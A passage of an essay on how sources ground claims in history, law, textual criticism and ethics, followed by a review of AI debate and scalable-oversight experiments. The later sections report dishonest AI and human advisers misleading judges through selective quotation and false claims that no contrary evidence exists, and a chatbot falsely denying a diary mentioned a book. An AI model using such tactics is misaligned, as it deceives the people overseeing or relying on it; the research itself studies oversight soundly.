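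Collingwood also argues that criticism can show that a historian must not use a statement, but never that anyone must believe it. The historian must discard the statement if the witness was lying or ignorant, but even when the critic finds nothing wrong, the witness may still have made a mistake on this one occasion.

He presents his alternative as a detective story. Somebody has stabbed John Doe, a blackmailer, at his desk. The rector's daughter, who lives next door, confesses. Her confession is false, so a scissors-and-paste historian would discard it. The village constable instead asks why she is lying, and works out that she is protecting her young man, Richard Roe, whom she suspects. A detective inspector then clears Richard. Richard's tracks show that he was still only a few yards from the rectory when the rain began. He would have left mud in the study, since a killer in a hurry would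 not have stopped to take off his shoes, but there is none. The inspector identifies the rector as the murderer from the ashes of a pair of gloves in the rectory dustbin and paint from Doe's gate on the rector's jacket.

The inspector had to infer that Richard was innocent. In the simplest form of grounding, a grader compares each claim with one cited passage. That grader would fail the inspector's correct conclusion, because no passage in the case file states it, and would pass the false claim that the rector's daughter killed John Doe, because her confession can be cited. A more generous rule would let a claim rest on several pieces of evidence and an explicit inference, but then somebody has to judge the inference.

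Collingwood goes further and claims that a genuine historical argument can be as conclusive as a mathematical proof. He offers little support for this beyond the experience of historians who have made such arguments, and he admits as much, writing "I am not arguing; I am telling him." His own story gives the claim little support, because the step that clears Richard depends on a guess about what a murderer in a hurry would do with his shoes, and Collingwood concedes that detectives settle for less than certainty. Historians can use false statements as evidence and reach conclusions that no witness stated without having anything like a proof checker.

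### Rival stories from the same facts

If historians have to draw their own conclusions, two of them may draw different ones from the same records. White (1973), in *Metahistory*, gives a reason to expect this even of careful historians. A chronicle lists events in order of date, and a historian turns it into a story by making some events beginnings, others endings and others steps on the way. The death of a king can be a beginning in one history, an ending in another and a step on the way in a third, and all three may date it correctly.

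White then sorts the great nineteenth-century historians by the kind of story they told. Michelet wrote romances, in which a hero triumphs over the world. Ranke wrote comedies, in which opposing forces are finally reconciled. Tocqueville wrote tragedies and Burckhardt satires. According to White, new documents could not refute their visions of history, and the best grounds for choosing between them are "ultimately aesthetic or moral rather than epistemological".

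The two readings of *Der Giftpilz* fit this account. Historians who treat the book as a step in the escalation of 1938 can cite the same diary entry and print run as those who treat it as one more title from Streicher's firm.

But White's claim is narrower than people sometimes think. He notes that the events historians describe, unlike a novelist's, exist outside the writer's mind. He also sets aside the question of whether one historian's account is more correct than another's. Many historical claims fall between a bare date and a vision of the whole past. If somebody argues, for example, that the regime used *Der Giftpilz* to prepare children for violence, historians can look for orders from the education ministry, deliveries to schools and teachers' reports. Finding them would support the escalation thesis, and a thorough search that found none would weaken it, whatever the historians'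 tastes.

White's best-known opponent was the Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg, who described their dispute in an interview, *Carlo Ginzburg in Conversation with Filippo Barbera and Maurizio Catino* (2026). In a 1990 lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, White argued that there is no rigorous difference between historical and fictional narratives, since both rely on rhetoric. Ginzburg objected that this left no way to refute Holocaust deniers such as Robert Faurisson. White considered the deniers' position morally offensive, but held that a lie can be harder to tell from a misinterpretation when an event is less well documented than the Holocaust.

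Ginzburg replied in "Just One Witness". The title refers to a Roman law rule that a single witness's testimony counts for nothing. Ginzburg thought historians should not follow it. The essay begins with a massacre in 1348 that destroyed the Jewish community of La Baume in Provence. One man survived because he was away, and he recorded what had happened in a copy of the Torah. If historians needed plentiful evidence to refute a lie about a massacre, the killers could protect the lie by leaving few witnesses alive.

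Historians can accept this and still respect the rule that a single statement justifies only "Thucydides states", though the two seem to conflict. One witness may not be enough to establish every detail, but may still be enough to make a flat denial indefensible. Historians can also ask how the note came to exist, as Collingwood's constable did with the confession. It is hard to see why a man would invent the destruction of his own community and write it in a holy book.

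White later softened his position. In *Historijska pripovjednost i problem istine* (2004), the Croatian translation of an essay he wrote for the same volume as Ginzburg's, he still held that every representation of the past is to some extent relative. But he also allowed that the facts would justify rejecting a history that presented the Third Reich as a comedy or a pastoral, if its author meant it literally. So White accepted that facts can rule out some kinds of story as well as some dates, and he and Ginzburg disagree mainly about how many kinds of story they can rule out.

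White told an Italian newspaper that *The Cheese and the Worms*, Ginzburg's book about a sixteenth-century miller tried for heresy, was a work of imagination based on a document of a few lines. Ginzburg notes that the trial records fill 250 printed pages, which anyone can check. This refutes White's claim about the length of the source, but it doesn't show that Ginzburg was right about where the miller got his ideas, which other historians have disputed.

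The historian Carlo Ginzburg was suspicious of evidence he found too easily. As a young man he hoped to show that witchcraft was a crude form of class struggle, and he soon found the 1519 trial of Chiara Signorini, a peasant accused of cursing the landlady who had evicted her. The case fitted his thesis perfectly, and he was disappointed. He was interested in Chiara's description of the Virgin Mary appearing to her with a red face, which neither he nor the inquisitor had expected. The inquisitor was trying to make her say that the apparition was the devil, so he is unlikely to have suggested this detail. In *Searching for the Unexpected*, an interview with The Point from about 2016, Ginzburg calls it "a disaster" when historians find what they are looking for. Anyone who asks an AI system for evidence to support a thesis runs this risk, and checking the citations will not reveal it, because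 they may all be sound.

After an Italian court convicted his friend Adriano Sofri of ordering a murder, Ginzburg applied these skills to about 3,000 typed pages from the trial and published a book on the weaknesses of the case. Sofri still received a 22-year sentence. Ginzburg thought that judges and historians both look for truth through evidence, but that only judges have to pass judgement. Collingwood similarly contrasts a jury, which has to give its verdict now, with a historian, who can wait as long as necessary.

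### When the text is the law

Courts also work with documents that don't report anything, such as statutes. A statute that sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour can't be false in the way that a diary entry mentioning rain on a dry day can. If the right body enacted the statute and nobody has repealed it or struck it down, the limit is 30. Origin proves far more in law than in history, because an authentic statute gets its authority from where it came from. Origin also takes more care to establish in law, because an exact quotation from a real judgment is not the law if it comes from a dissenting judge.

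Most of the argument is about how far the words of a valid rule determine its application. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He later used the term "open texture" to describe how every general word has cases where it is unclear whether the word applies. He thought that judges have to use discretion in the penumbra and decide what the law ought to be, rather as a legislator does.

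Hart was answering the American legal realists, who stressed how often legal rules fail to determine a result. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart thought they had spent too much time on difficult appeals and had forgotten the many cases that nobody bothers to litigate. At least one realist, Karl Llewellyn, knew this. He wrote that litigated cases bear the same relation to the whole pool of disputes as homicidal mania does to normal life. Test questions drawn from reported judgments will also be unrepresentative, because they leave out the cases that nobody litigates.

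The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller challenged the part of the example that Hart had probably thought was uncontroversial. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked about a group of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what it is for.

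More documents might not answer that question either. Schauer notes that Fuller used "purpose" to mean what a reasonable person would take a reasonable rule to be for, not what its drafters had in mind. A researcher could find the parks committee's minutes, with every member's reasons, and still have to argue about whether the rule bars the truck. Most legal theorists seem to have sided with Hart on the narrower point that rules have a core of literal meaning, and Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, sees a strong consensus for him. But the truck example shows that a judge who sticks to literal meaning will sometimes get a silly result.

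Ronald Dworkin, another American legal philosopher, posed a more radical challenge. *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate* (Shapiro, 2007) dates it to a 1967 article. Dworkin's favourite example was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The will was valid, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Two of the seven judges thought the statute required the court to let him inherit.

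Dworkin argued that the majority had applied the law rather than gone outside it and used discretion, because legal principles are part of the law and have weight even when no statute contains them. In his view, the right answer in a hard case is the one that follows from the best overall justification of the community's statutes and past decisions. He imagined a judge named Hercules with unlimited time and ability to work this out. Real judges will disagree about the result, but Dworkin did not think this showed that there is no right answer.

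Hart never published a full reply in his lifetime. According to Stavropoulos's *The Debate That Never Was* (2017), his reply appeared in 1994 as a postscript that an editor had put together from an unfinished manuscript. In it, Hart accepted that judges rely on principles but still thought that the law leaves some cases open, and that judges have to make new law in those cases.

Neither Hart's theory nor Dworkin's supplies ground truth for an AI judge that interprets statutes. If Hart is right, a question in the penumbra has no correct legal answer until a court decides it, so before then the AI judge's answer can't be right or wrong. If Dworkin is right, there is a correct answer, but people can reach it only by making the legal argument themselves.

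Once a court has ruled, a researcher can compare an AI judge's decision with the ruling, but the ruling may be wrong. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart distinguishes between a scorer whose decisions are final and one who can't make a mistake. A football referee's decision stands even if everybody saw that the ball did not cross the line, so a system that predicts the referee perfectly will reproduce the referee's mistakes. Such a system may be exactly what a client needs when deciding whether to sue, but it is less useful to a judge on the highest court, who has to decide whether the earlier rulings were right.

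### Three manuscripts and a lost original

Textual critics try to establish what an author wrote when the author's own copy is lost. Their primary sources are witnesses, like a historian's, but each is evidence of the wording of another text. Part of the best-known method for comparing them is mechanical, which is easiest to see in an invented example.

Suppose that a chronicle survives in three manuscripts, A, B and C, which differ in the places listed here.

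| Place | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the king crossed the river | with forty ships | with forty sheep | with forty sheep |
| Month | March | May | May |
| Time of day | dawn | dawn | noon |
| Line missing | in chapter 2 | in chapter 5 | in chapter 9 |

An editor starts with readings that are certainly wrong. In all three manuscripts the next sentence is "the ships then went back for the horses", so "sheep", which B and C share, must be a mistake. Two scribes working separately from a correct text would probably not both have made it, so B and C very likely got it from the same source.

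Each of the three manuscripts lacks a line that the other two have, and each gap leaves a broken sentence that no scribe could have repaired by guessing. None of the three can therefore be the source of another, so B and C must both descend from a lost copy that already had "sheep". Editors usually give a lost copy a Greek letter, here β. The latest common ancestor of all the surviving manuscripts is called the archetype.

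```
          archetype (lost)
           /          \
          A          β (lost)
                      /    \
                     B      C
```

An editor can settle the time of day almost mechanically from the tree. A and B both have "dawn" and descend from the archetype by different routes, so the archetype almost certainly had "dawn" and somebody changed it on the way to C.

B and C both have May, but they only repeat what was in β, so they count as one witness against one and the tree can't settle the month. The editor has to consider which month fits the rest of the chronicle and which word a scribe is more likely to have changed into the other. In a larger example from Langlois and Seignobos, eighteen copies have one reading and two have another. If seventeen of the eighteen descend from the eighteenth, the majority reading has a single witness.

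The editor also used judgement at the first step, in deciding that "sheep" was the mistake. Only shared errors show that two manuscripts are related, because two scribes can copy the same correct reading independently. Suppose the editor decided instead that "sheep" was right, because an army needs food, and that the scribe of A changed it to match the ships in the next sentence. B and C would then have no error in common, and β would disappear from the tree. B and C would count as two independent witnesses for May, and the editor would change the date of the crossing to May.

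Computer programs borrowed from evolutionary biology can group manuscripts by their differences without information about which readings are errors. The tree they produce has no root, so it shows which manuscripts are close to each other but not where the original belongs. An editor still has to decide which changes came first.

Langlois and Seignobos overstate the principle of shared errors when they call it inconceivable that several copyists would make the same mistakes independently. Two tired scribes might well confuse "ships" with "sheep". Editors therefore prefer to rely on errors that two scribes are unlikely to both make by chance, such as omitting the same long passage. They also have trouble placing copies that mix readings from two manuscripts, because a copy with more than one parent does not fit on a simple tree.

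Sometimes every manuscript is wrong. One of Seneca's letters had a sentence about the word "philosophy" that made no sense, and scholars supposed that words were missing. In the nineteenth century the Danish scholar Johan Nicolai Madvig realised that the early copies had no spaces between words, and that a scribe had divided the letters in the wrong place. He changed *quidam et sapientiam* to *quid amet. Sapientiam*, so that the sentence now said that the name "philosophy" shows what philosophy loves. Scholars accept the change because it neatly explains the nonsense. A program that checked his corrected sentence against the old reading would have rejected it. The same difficulty arises when AI systems restore damaged inscriptions, because the missing letters are not on the stone.

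The French medievalist Joseph Bédier came to distrust the trees altogether. In a 1928 article, he reported that of 110 family trees that editors had drawn for medieval French texts, 105 had exactly two main branches. He did not believe that scribes' copying had produced such a regular pattern. An editor whose tree has three branches must accept a reading that two of them share, but an editor with only two branches can choose the better reading whenever they differ. Bédier suspected that editors kept looking for shared errors until only two branches were left, without realising why they stopped there. Other scholars replied that so many manuscripts have been lost that two-branched trees could be common anyway. They may well be right, but that doesn't show that any particular editor stopped at the right point.

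Bédier's remedy was to choose one good manuscript and print it with as few corrections as possible. The English poet and classicist A. E. Housman had already ridiculed editors of Latin poetry for something similar. Editors call a manuscript the best because it is right most often in the places where they can test it, so it is reasonable to prefer it when nothing else separates two readings. But an editor who follows it wherever it makes sense assumes that its mistakes never make sense, and Housman saw no reason to assume this. In a 1921 lecture, he compared the textual critic to "a dog hunting for fleas". A dog that relied on statistics about where fleas live would catch one only by accident, he said, because it has to deal with each flea individually.

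Housman's argument also applies to Shulman's plan to choose an AI system by its record on verifiable questions. Choosing the system with the best record is sensible when there is nothing else to go on, but that record is no reason to stop examining each of its answers.

The choice between Bédier and Housman is also a choice between groundedness and truth. A reader can look up almost every word of Bédier's edition in an existing manuscript. An edition in Housman's manner may be closer to what the author wrote, but it may contain sentences that are in no manuscript. Langlois and Seignobos recommend printing the reconstructed text with the rejected readings in the notes, so that a competent reader can disagree. Many editors have adopted this compromise.

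### Moral arguments and moral authority

Sources settle some questions in ethics easily. If somebody claims that Immanuel Kant would have allowed a lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, a reader can open Kant's 1797 essay on the subject and find that he forbids it. The essay doesn't settle whether Kant was right. Most readers think he was wrong, and they would need a better argument, rather than more research into what he wrote, to have a reason to change their minds.

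The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to assess such arguments. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he starts with considered judgements, which are moral beliefs that people hold confidently and form when they are calm and have nothing to gain. His examples include the belief that religious intolerance is unjust. He then looks for principles that would explain these judgements. The principles and judgements will conflict somewhere. For example, the principle that people should always do whatever saves the most lives seems to allow a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Someone who holds the principle has to give it up, modify it or accept the killing. Rawls allowed either the judgements or the principles to be revised, and he called the state in which they fit together reflective equilibrium.

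In the more demanding version of reflective equilibrium, which Rawls came to prefer, people also have to consider the main rival theories and the arguments for them. Reading helps with this, since someone who has never read Kant may not know that there is a serious case against lying even to murderers. A text can also show that a principle has a consequence nobody had noticed. If that consequence conflicts with something the reader believes, the text can only present the conflict, and the reader has to decide what to give up.

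Critics object that beliefs can be consistent and still wrong. In a 2010 article, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgements include a duty to kill people at random occasionally. This person could follow Rawls's method perfectly and arrive at consistent but appalling principles. Bentham's Bulldog had the same worry about an AI system that reasons flawlessly from bad intuitions. T. M. Scanlon defends the method by arguing that the alternatives are illusory, because anyone who rejects a starting judgement has to rely on some other judgement to do it. He may be right that nothing better is available, but there is still no independent answer against which to score the method, or an AI system that uses it.

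People might avoid all this by asking someone wiser. Philosophers call this moral testimony, and disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with it. Alison Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and begins to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend and believes the friend's answer that it is. Most people would see nothing odd in Eleanor trusting her friend about the time of a train. Hills accepts that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too.

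David Enoch (2014) defends moral deference. If a friend has a better record than Eleanor on moral questions, refusing to follow the friend's advice makes her more likely to wrong somebody, and it seems self-indulgent to take that risk for the sake of her own understanding. The argument is strong when Eleanor has to act soon and has good evidence of the friend's record. Such evidence is scarce, because people can't check moral advice against the outcome as they can advice about trains.

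Collingwood's view of history resembles Hills's view of ethics. He thought that a historian who accepts a ready-made answer has stopped doing history, even if the answer is true. On both views, citations are useful mainly because they let readers follow the reasons for themselves. If an AI system answers Eleanor's moral question with a verdict and a list of distinguished philosophers who agree, she is still relying on testimony, as she was when she trusted her friend. She may not need to defer to anyone if the system sets out the philosophers' arguments, with passages she can look up.

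In some traditions, however, a text carries moral authority, and much of what applies to statutes applies there too. Muslim scholars use what historians call external criticism when they assess hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. They examine the chain of people who passed each report on, because there is little reason to treat a report with a broken chain as morally binding.

Interpreters may still have authority over the text. In a story in the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with all his colleagues about whether a certain oven is ritually pure. A voice from heaven announces that he is right. Rabbi Joshua answers with a phrase from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven," and the majority prevails. Another rabbi supports majority rule with a few words from Exodus about following the many, although in its plain sense the verse warns against following the many into wrongdoing. A grader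 who knew only the verse would call the citation misgrounded. Within the tradition the ruling is valid, and an outsider disputing it would have to argue about who is entitled to interpret the text.

The table sets out what a source contributes in each field.

| Field | What the source is | What it can refute | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | A trace of an event | A wrong date, author or quotation, and any account that the records contradict | Which of the accounts that fit the records is best |
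| Law | The authority itself, if valid and in force | A false claim about what a statute or judgment contains, and a reading that denies a clear case | How the rule applies in the penumbra |
| Textual scholarship | A witness to a lost original | A majority made up of dependent copies, and a late change in one line of descent | Which reading is the error when the main branches disagree |
| Ethics | A record of arguments, or an authority for those who accept it | A false report of what a thinker or scripture taught | Whether the argument is sound or the authority deserved |

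## Experiments in which the judge sees quotations or evidence from a text

Someone overseeing an AI system often hasn't read the source and sees only the passages the system chose to quote, whereas a historian who disputes a reading of a diary can open the diary. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments that put human and AI judges in the overseer's position and score them against a known right answer.

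### A story the judge cannot read

Most of these experiments use debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. In the usual design, two debaters read a short story that the judge cannot see. The judge gets a question about the story, with one right and one wrong answer. Each debater argues for one answer, and the judge picks a winner. The debaters may quote the story, and a program marks a quotation as genuine if it matches the text. The judge then knows those words are in the story but has to rely on the debaters for everything else.

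*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the arguments a judge might read. In one story, an alien ship is carrying off a group of people, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship warns that its masters will be displeased if anyone arrives damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. Another writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted a line in which the ship explains that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you."

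A program that checks quotations would pass both sides. The judge has to decide which answer the shared line supports, and can do so confidently only after seeing the second line. A student who asks a chatbot about the Goebbels diary faces much the same problem if the chatbot quotes one entry accurately but leaves out the next.

The experiments are easier than real interpretation in several ways, mostly because they need an answer key. The questions come from the hard subset of QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the text got each of these hard questions wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues kept only questions for which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the correct answer and rated it unambiguous. This made the withheld answers reliable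 but removed the interpretive questions.

The source is also simpler than a historical one. A diary can be wrong about what happened in 1938, but a science-fiction story is usually the only authority on its own events, so a judge rarely has to ask whether it is reliable. The stories are only about 5,000 words long, and the judge doesn't have to consider what other archives might contain. The judge also knows that one of the two answers is supposed to be right, whereas two historians arguing about *Der Giftpilz* could both be wrong.

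Some questions were still ambiguous after all this filtering. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked their debaters after each debate whether the official answer was correct. The debaters rated it completely arguable 10% of the time and more likely wrong than right 3% of the time. In such cases the judge had to guess what the question's writer had in mind.

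### Early results, 2022 to 2024

The debaters in the first four experiments were people or models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, which newer systems have long surpassed, so the accuracies are a poor guide to what current models could do. The comparisons between conditions still help to explain when quotations are useful to a judge.

The earliest experiments, by Parrish and colleagues, found that arguments didn't help judges. The first gave judges one argument for each answer. The second added a round of counter-arguments by ten professional writers, and used the 16 best of the 32 judges the researchers tried out. These judges always saw short extracts from the story and could look at the story itself for up to five minutes per judgement. With only the story and the extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time. When they also saw arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time after the first round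 and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be chance. Arguments also didn't help when the researchers encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

The group's first study had found that the extracts improved accuracy, so everyone in the second study received them. The negative result therefore concerns only the arguments. Judges who had the relevant passages and a few minutes with the story did no better when two people also argued about it.

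Michael and colleagues hid the story completely. They also let judges question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they wanted, though continuing slightly lowered the judges' scores. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team. For comparison, some judges took part in an arrangement called consultancy, in which they questioned a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

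Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some of the questions were flawed. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average and single advisers revealed 5.8%, so the judges who saw more of the text were right less often. More genuine quotations are therefore not necessarily better evidence, since it also matters who chose them and whether anyone had a reason to quote passages that supported the other side.

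When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. Dishonest GPT-4 advisers fooled their judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human advisers.

Khan and colleagues improved debates between AI models by selecting the most persuasive arguments. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a second model predicted the judge would find most convincing. Twenty-one human judges and several AI judges then read three-round debates. Human judges were right 88% of the time, against 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The best AI judge, also GPT-4-Turbo, was right 76% of the time, against 48% without a debate. With a single adviser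 instead of a debate, people were right 78% of the time and the AI judge 54%.

Selecting more persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, because debaters improved more when they were defending the right answer, but selecting more persuasive single advisers made the judge less accurate. This matters for chatbots trained on human approval, which work much more like single advisers than debaters.

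Much of the help the judges got seems to have come from the quotations. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey before the main test, 13 (81%) reported relying mostly on quotations. Such self-reports can be wrong, but Khan and colleagues also tested the point directly with an AI judge. It did worst with arguments alone, better with both arguments and quotations, and best with quotations alone. Any free prose gave the debater with the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find a debate easier to read with them.

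The researchers expect useful forms of debate to need verifiable evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. Even a program that verifies quotations helps only if the judge pays attention to it. They told the AI judges to trust only the quotations the program had marked as genuine, but the judges sometimes believed the others too.

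The human judges also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. Discarding every judgement made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the human judges were right on 94% of those. The AI judges tended to be overconfident, so an AI judge's stated confidence may be a poor substitute for a measured error rate when deciding how far to trust it.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, to win debates against copies of itself. For the judge, they used a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier human judgements. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved. Training a single adviser to be convincing produced no such gain.

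Their comparison of four arrangements helps explain why debate works. A judge who heard a single adviser was right 68% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72% when the judge assessed an adviser for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. It was 75% when the judge read both advisers together, though neither adviser had seen the other's argument, and 77% in a full debate, where each side could reply to the other. So about seven points of the nine-point gain came from having a case for each answer, and at most two came from replies. One-round debates, which allowed no replies, helped the judge as much as two-round debates.

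Training also changed how the models used the story. Debaters quoted almost twice as many words as before training. Single advisers seemed to quote less, though that trend was noisy, and almost all the quotations in their second speech repeated those in their first. Apparently, models had to find evidence when they faced an opponent but could otherwise rely on assertion. Someone using a chatbot to investigate a historical thesis could simply ask for the best passages on each side and read them together, since a heated exchange between two chatbots may add very little.

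### Debate when the judge may already know the answer

In all four experiments the debaters could study a text that the judge had at most a few minutes to read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave them no such text to quote from. The debaters' advantage over the judges was that they were more capable or knew more. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short turns.

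In five experiments, 507 people recruited online each chose between two statements before and after either reading a debate or questioning a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who judged a debate alone, and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among those who questioned a single adviser. The researchers also tried AI judges weaker than the debaters. The table gives the results for people and for AI judges that were not told beforehand what to believe.

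| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes, a gain |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes, a gain |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, a loss |

The human judges' improvement is encouraging but modest. Guessing the second time would have raised their score from 41.3% to about 50%, so some of the rise may reflect a low starting point. They also finished well below most of the AI judges. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each subject verify them, so the answer key may contain errors.

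Carro and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between people and AI judges. The first, which they call plausible, is that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. Most of these facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, so the debates gave them little new information. In Khan's experiment, by contrast, a judge could not know what happened in a story without hearing from the debaters. The second explanation is that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and Gemma too weak to follow them. Carro and colleagues call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability, and because people and AI models differ in other ways too. It also doesn't fit their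 results well, because people benefited even though the gap was presumably largest for them.

If the first explanation is right, quotations should help an AI judge more with an unpublished diary than with a famous controversy. A model with no trace of the diary in its training data has to rely on the quoted passages. But that data may include thousands of pages about a controversy such as the origins of the First World War, and a few quotations might do little to change the model's judgement.

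A second version of the experiment gives some support for this. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to start from either a true or a false belief about the general topic. Debate then improved the accuracy of GPT-4o by seven percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by ten, but most judges with the false belief kept it. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved the most, rose only from 3.5% to 20.2% accuracy when it started from a false belief. The judges may partly have been obeying the instruction, so these figures could overstate how hard it is to change a view that a model picked up in training.

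Putting several AI judges on a panel did not reliably help. Carro and colleagues had panels discuss each debate after reading it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven judges from a mixture of models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had invented personal backgrounds, so the mixture of models may not fully explain the reversal. Still, the result is consistent with the concern that agreement among similar models is weak evidence. Human judges did better when the researchers simply combined their votes, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

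### How genuine quotations mislead

None of the errors in Khan's and Michael's experiments required a forged quotation. Both groups labelled the causes of error in the sessions where human judges chose the wrong answer. The table gives the causes most relevant to quotations. The percentages overlap because a mistake could have more than one cause.

| Cause of the mistake | Michael and colleagues, single adviser | Michael and colleagues, debate | Khan and colleagues, single adviser | Khan and colleagues, debate |
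|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | 52% | Does not apply | 74% | Does not apply |
| The honest side chose or used its evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| The judge overlooked or misread something | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| The right answer was hard to show with quotations | Not a category | Not a category | 5% | 26% |
| The right answer was only implicit in the story | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

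With a single adviser, missing evidence was by far the most common problem. A dishonest adviser could quote passages that made the wrong answer look plausible and avoid the ones that refuted it. Judges knew this and asked for evidence on the other side, but if none appeared, they could not tell whether the adviser was hiding it or it didn't exist. When Michael's participants compared notes, one tip for dishonest advisers was to tell the judge that the story contained no such evidence. ChatGPT put Waddington in the same position when it falsely claimed that Goebbels never mentioned *Der Giftpilz*, though nobody had asked it to deceive her.

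The judges developed some countermeasures. They asked advisers to include the lines around a quotation, to quote from the beginning and end of the story, or to explain passages the judge had picked more or less at random. They also described the rival interpretation and asked for evidence against it, since an adviser could not answer that by claiming there was nothing to quote. A student could use the same methods on an AI system's account of a diary by asking for the complete entry and the entries for the days before and after. This would catch selective quotation within an entry, though it would help less with evidence in a different archive.

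A debate makes the judge less likely to miss relevant evidence because the opponent has a reason to produce it, but the opponent has to find it first. In many of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater didn't use a passage in the story that would have supported the right answer or exposed a false claim. Michael and colleagues are hopeful because better debaters should miss fewer passages. They add that dishonest debaters would also improve, so only further experiments can show which effect is larger.

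Better debaters may help less when the text only implies the answer. Sometimes the reader of a story has to combine many hints, or notice that something never happens, and no single quotation proves the point. For example, a debater can't quote a passage to show that the alien ship's story never mentions bounty hunters. Collingwood's inspector had a similar problem, because no witness had said that the rector was the murderer. A judge who trusts only verified quotations will tend to favour whichever answer is easier to support with quotations.

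Implicit answers were involved in 4% of the mistakes in Michael's debates and 14% in Khan's. Khan's group also used a separate label for answers that were hard to demonstrate with quotations, which applied to 26% of mistakes. Michael and colleagues had only about 25 mistakes of each type, so their 4% is a single debate. The human debaters in that study may also have been better at explaining an inference than GPT-4-Turbo was. The 4% and 14% figures probably both understate the problem for history, because every question had an answer that careful readers of the whole story agreed on, which excludes many of the cases in which the answer is only implied.

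### Raw evidence and the AI's verdict

An AI system can also help a human judge by searching for evidence. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an assistant for people who check whether AI answers are factually correct. It searches for relevant sources and writes a report, and the person then decides. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, describes how the researchers measure whether people trust the assistant appropriately. They compare people's accuracy with and without the assistant, separately for cases where it is right and where it is wrong. If people do worse with the assistant than on their own when it is wrong, they trust it too much. If they still make mistakes when it is right, they trust it too little. An overall average can hide both problems, because a large gain on easy cases may offset harm on others.

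In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that the assistant made people more accurate, but that people relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. When they saw only the search results and evidence, they trusted it more appropriately. This is good support for grounding as a way of presenting AI work to people. It also agrees with Khan's finding that an AI judge did best with quotations and no commentary, although the two experiments used very different tasks.

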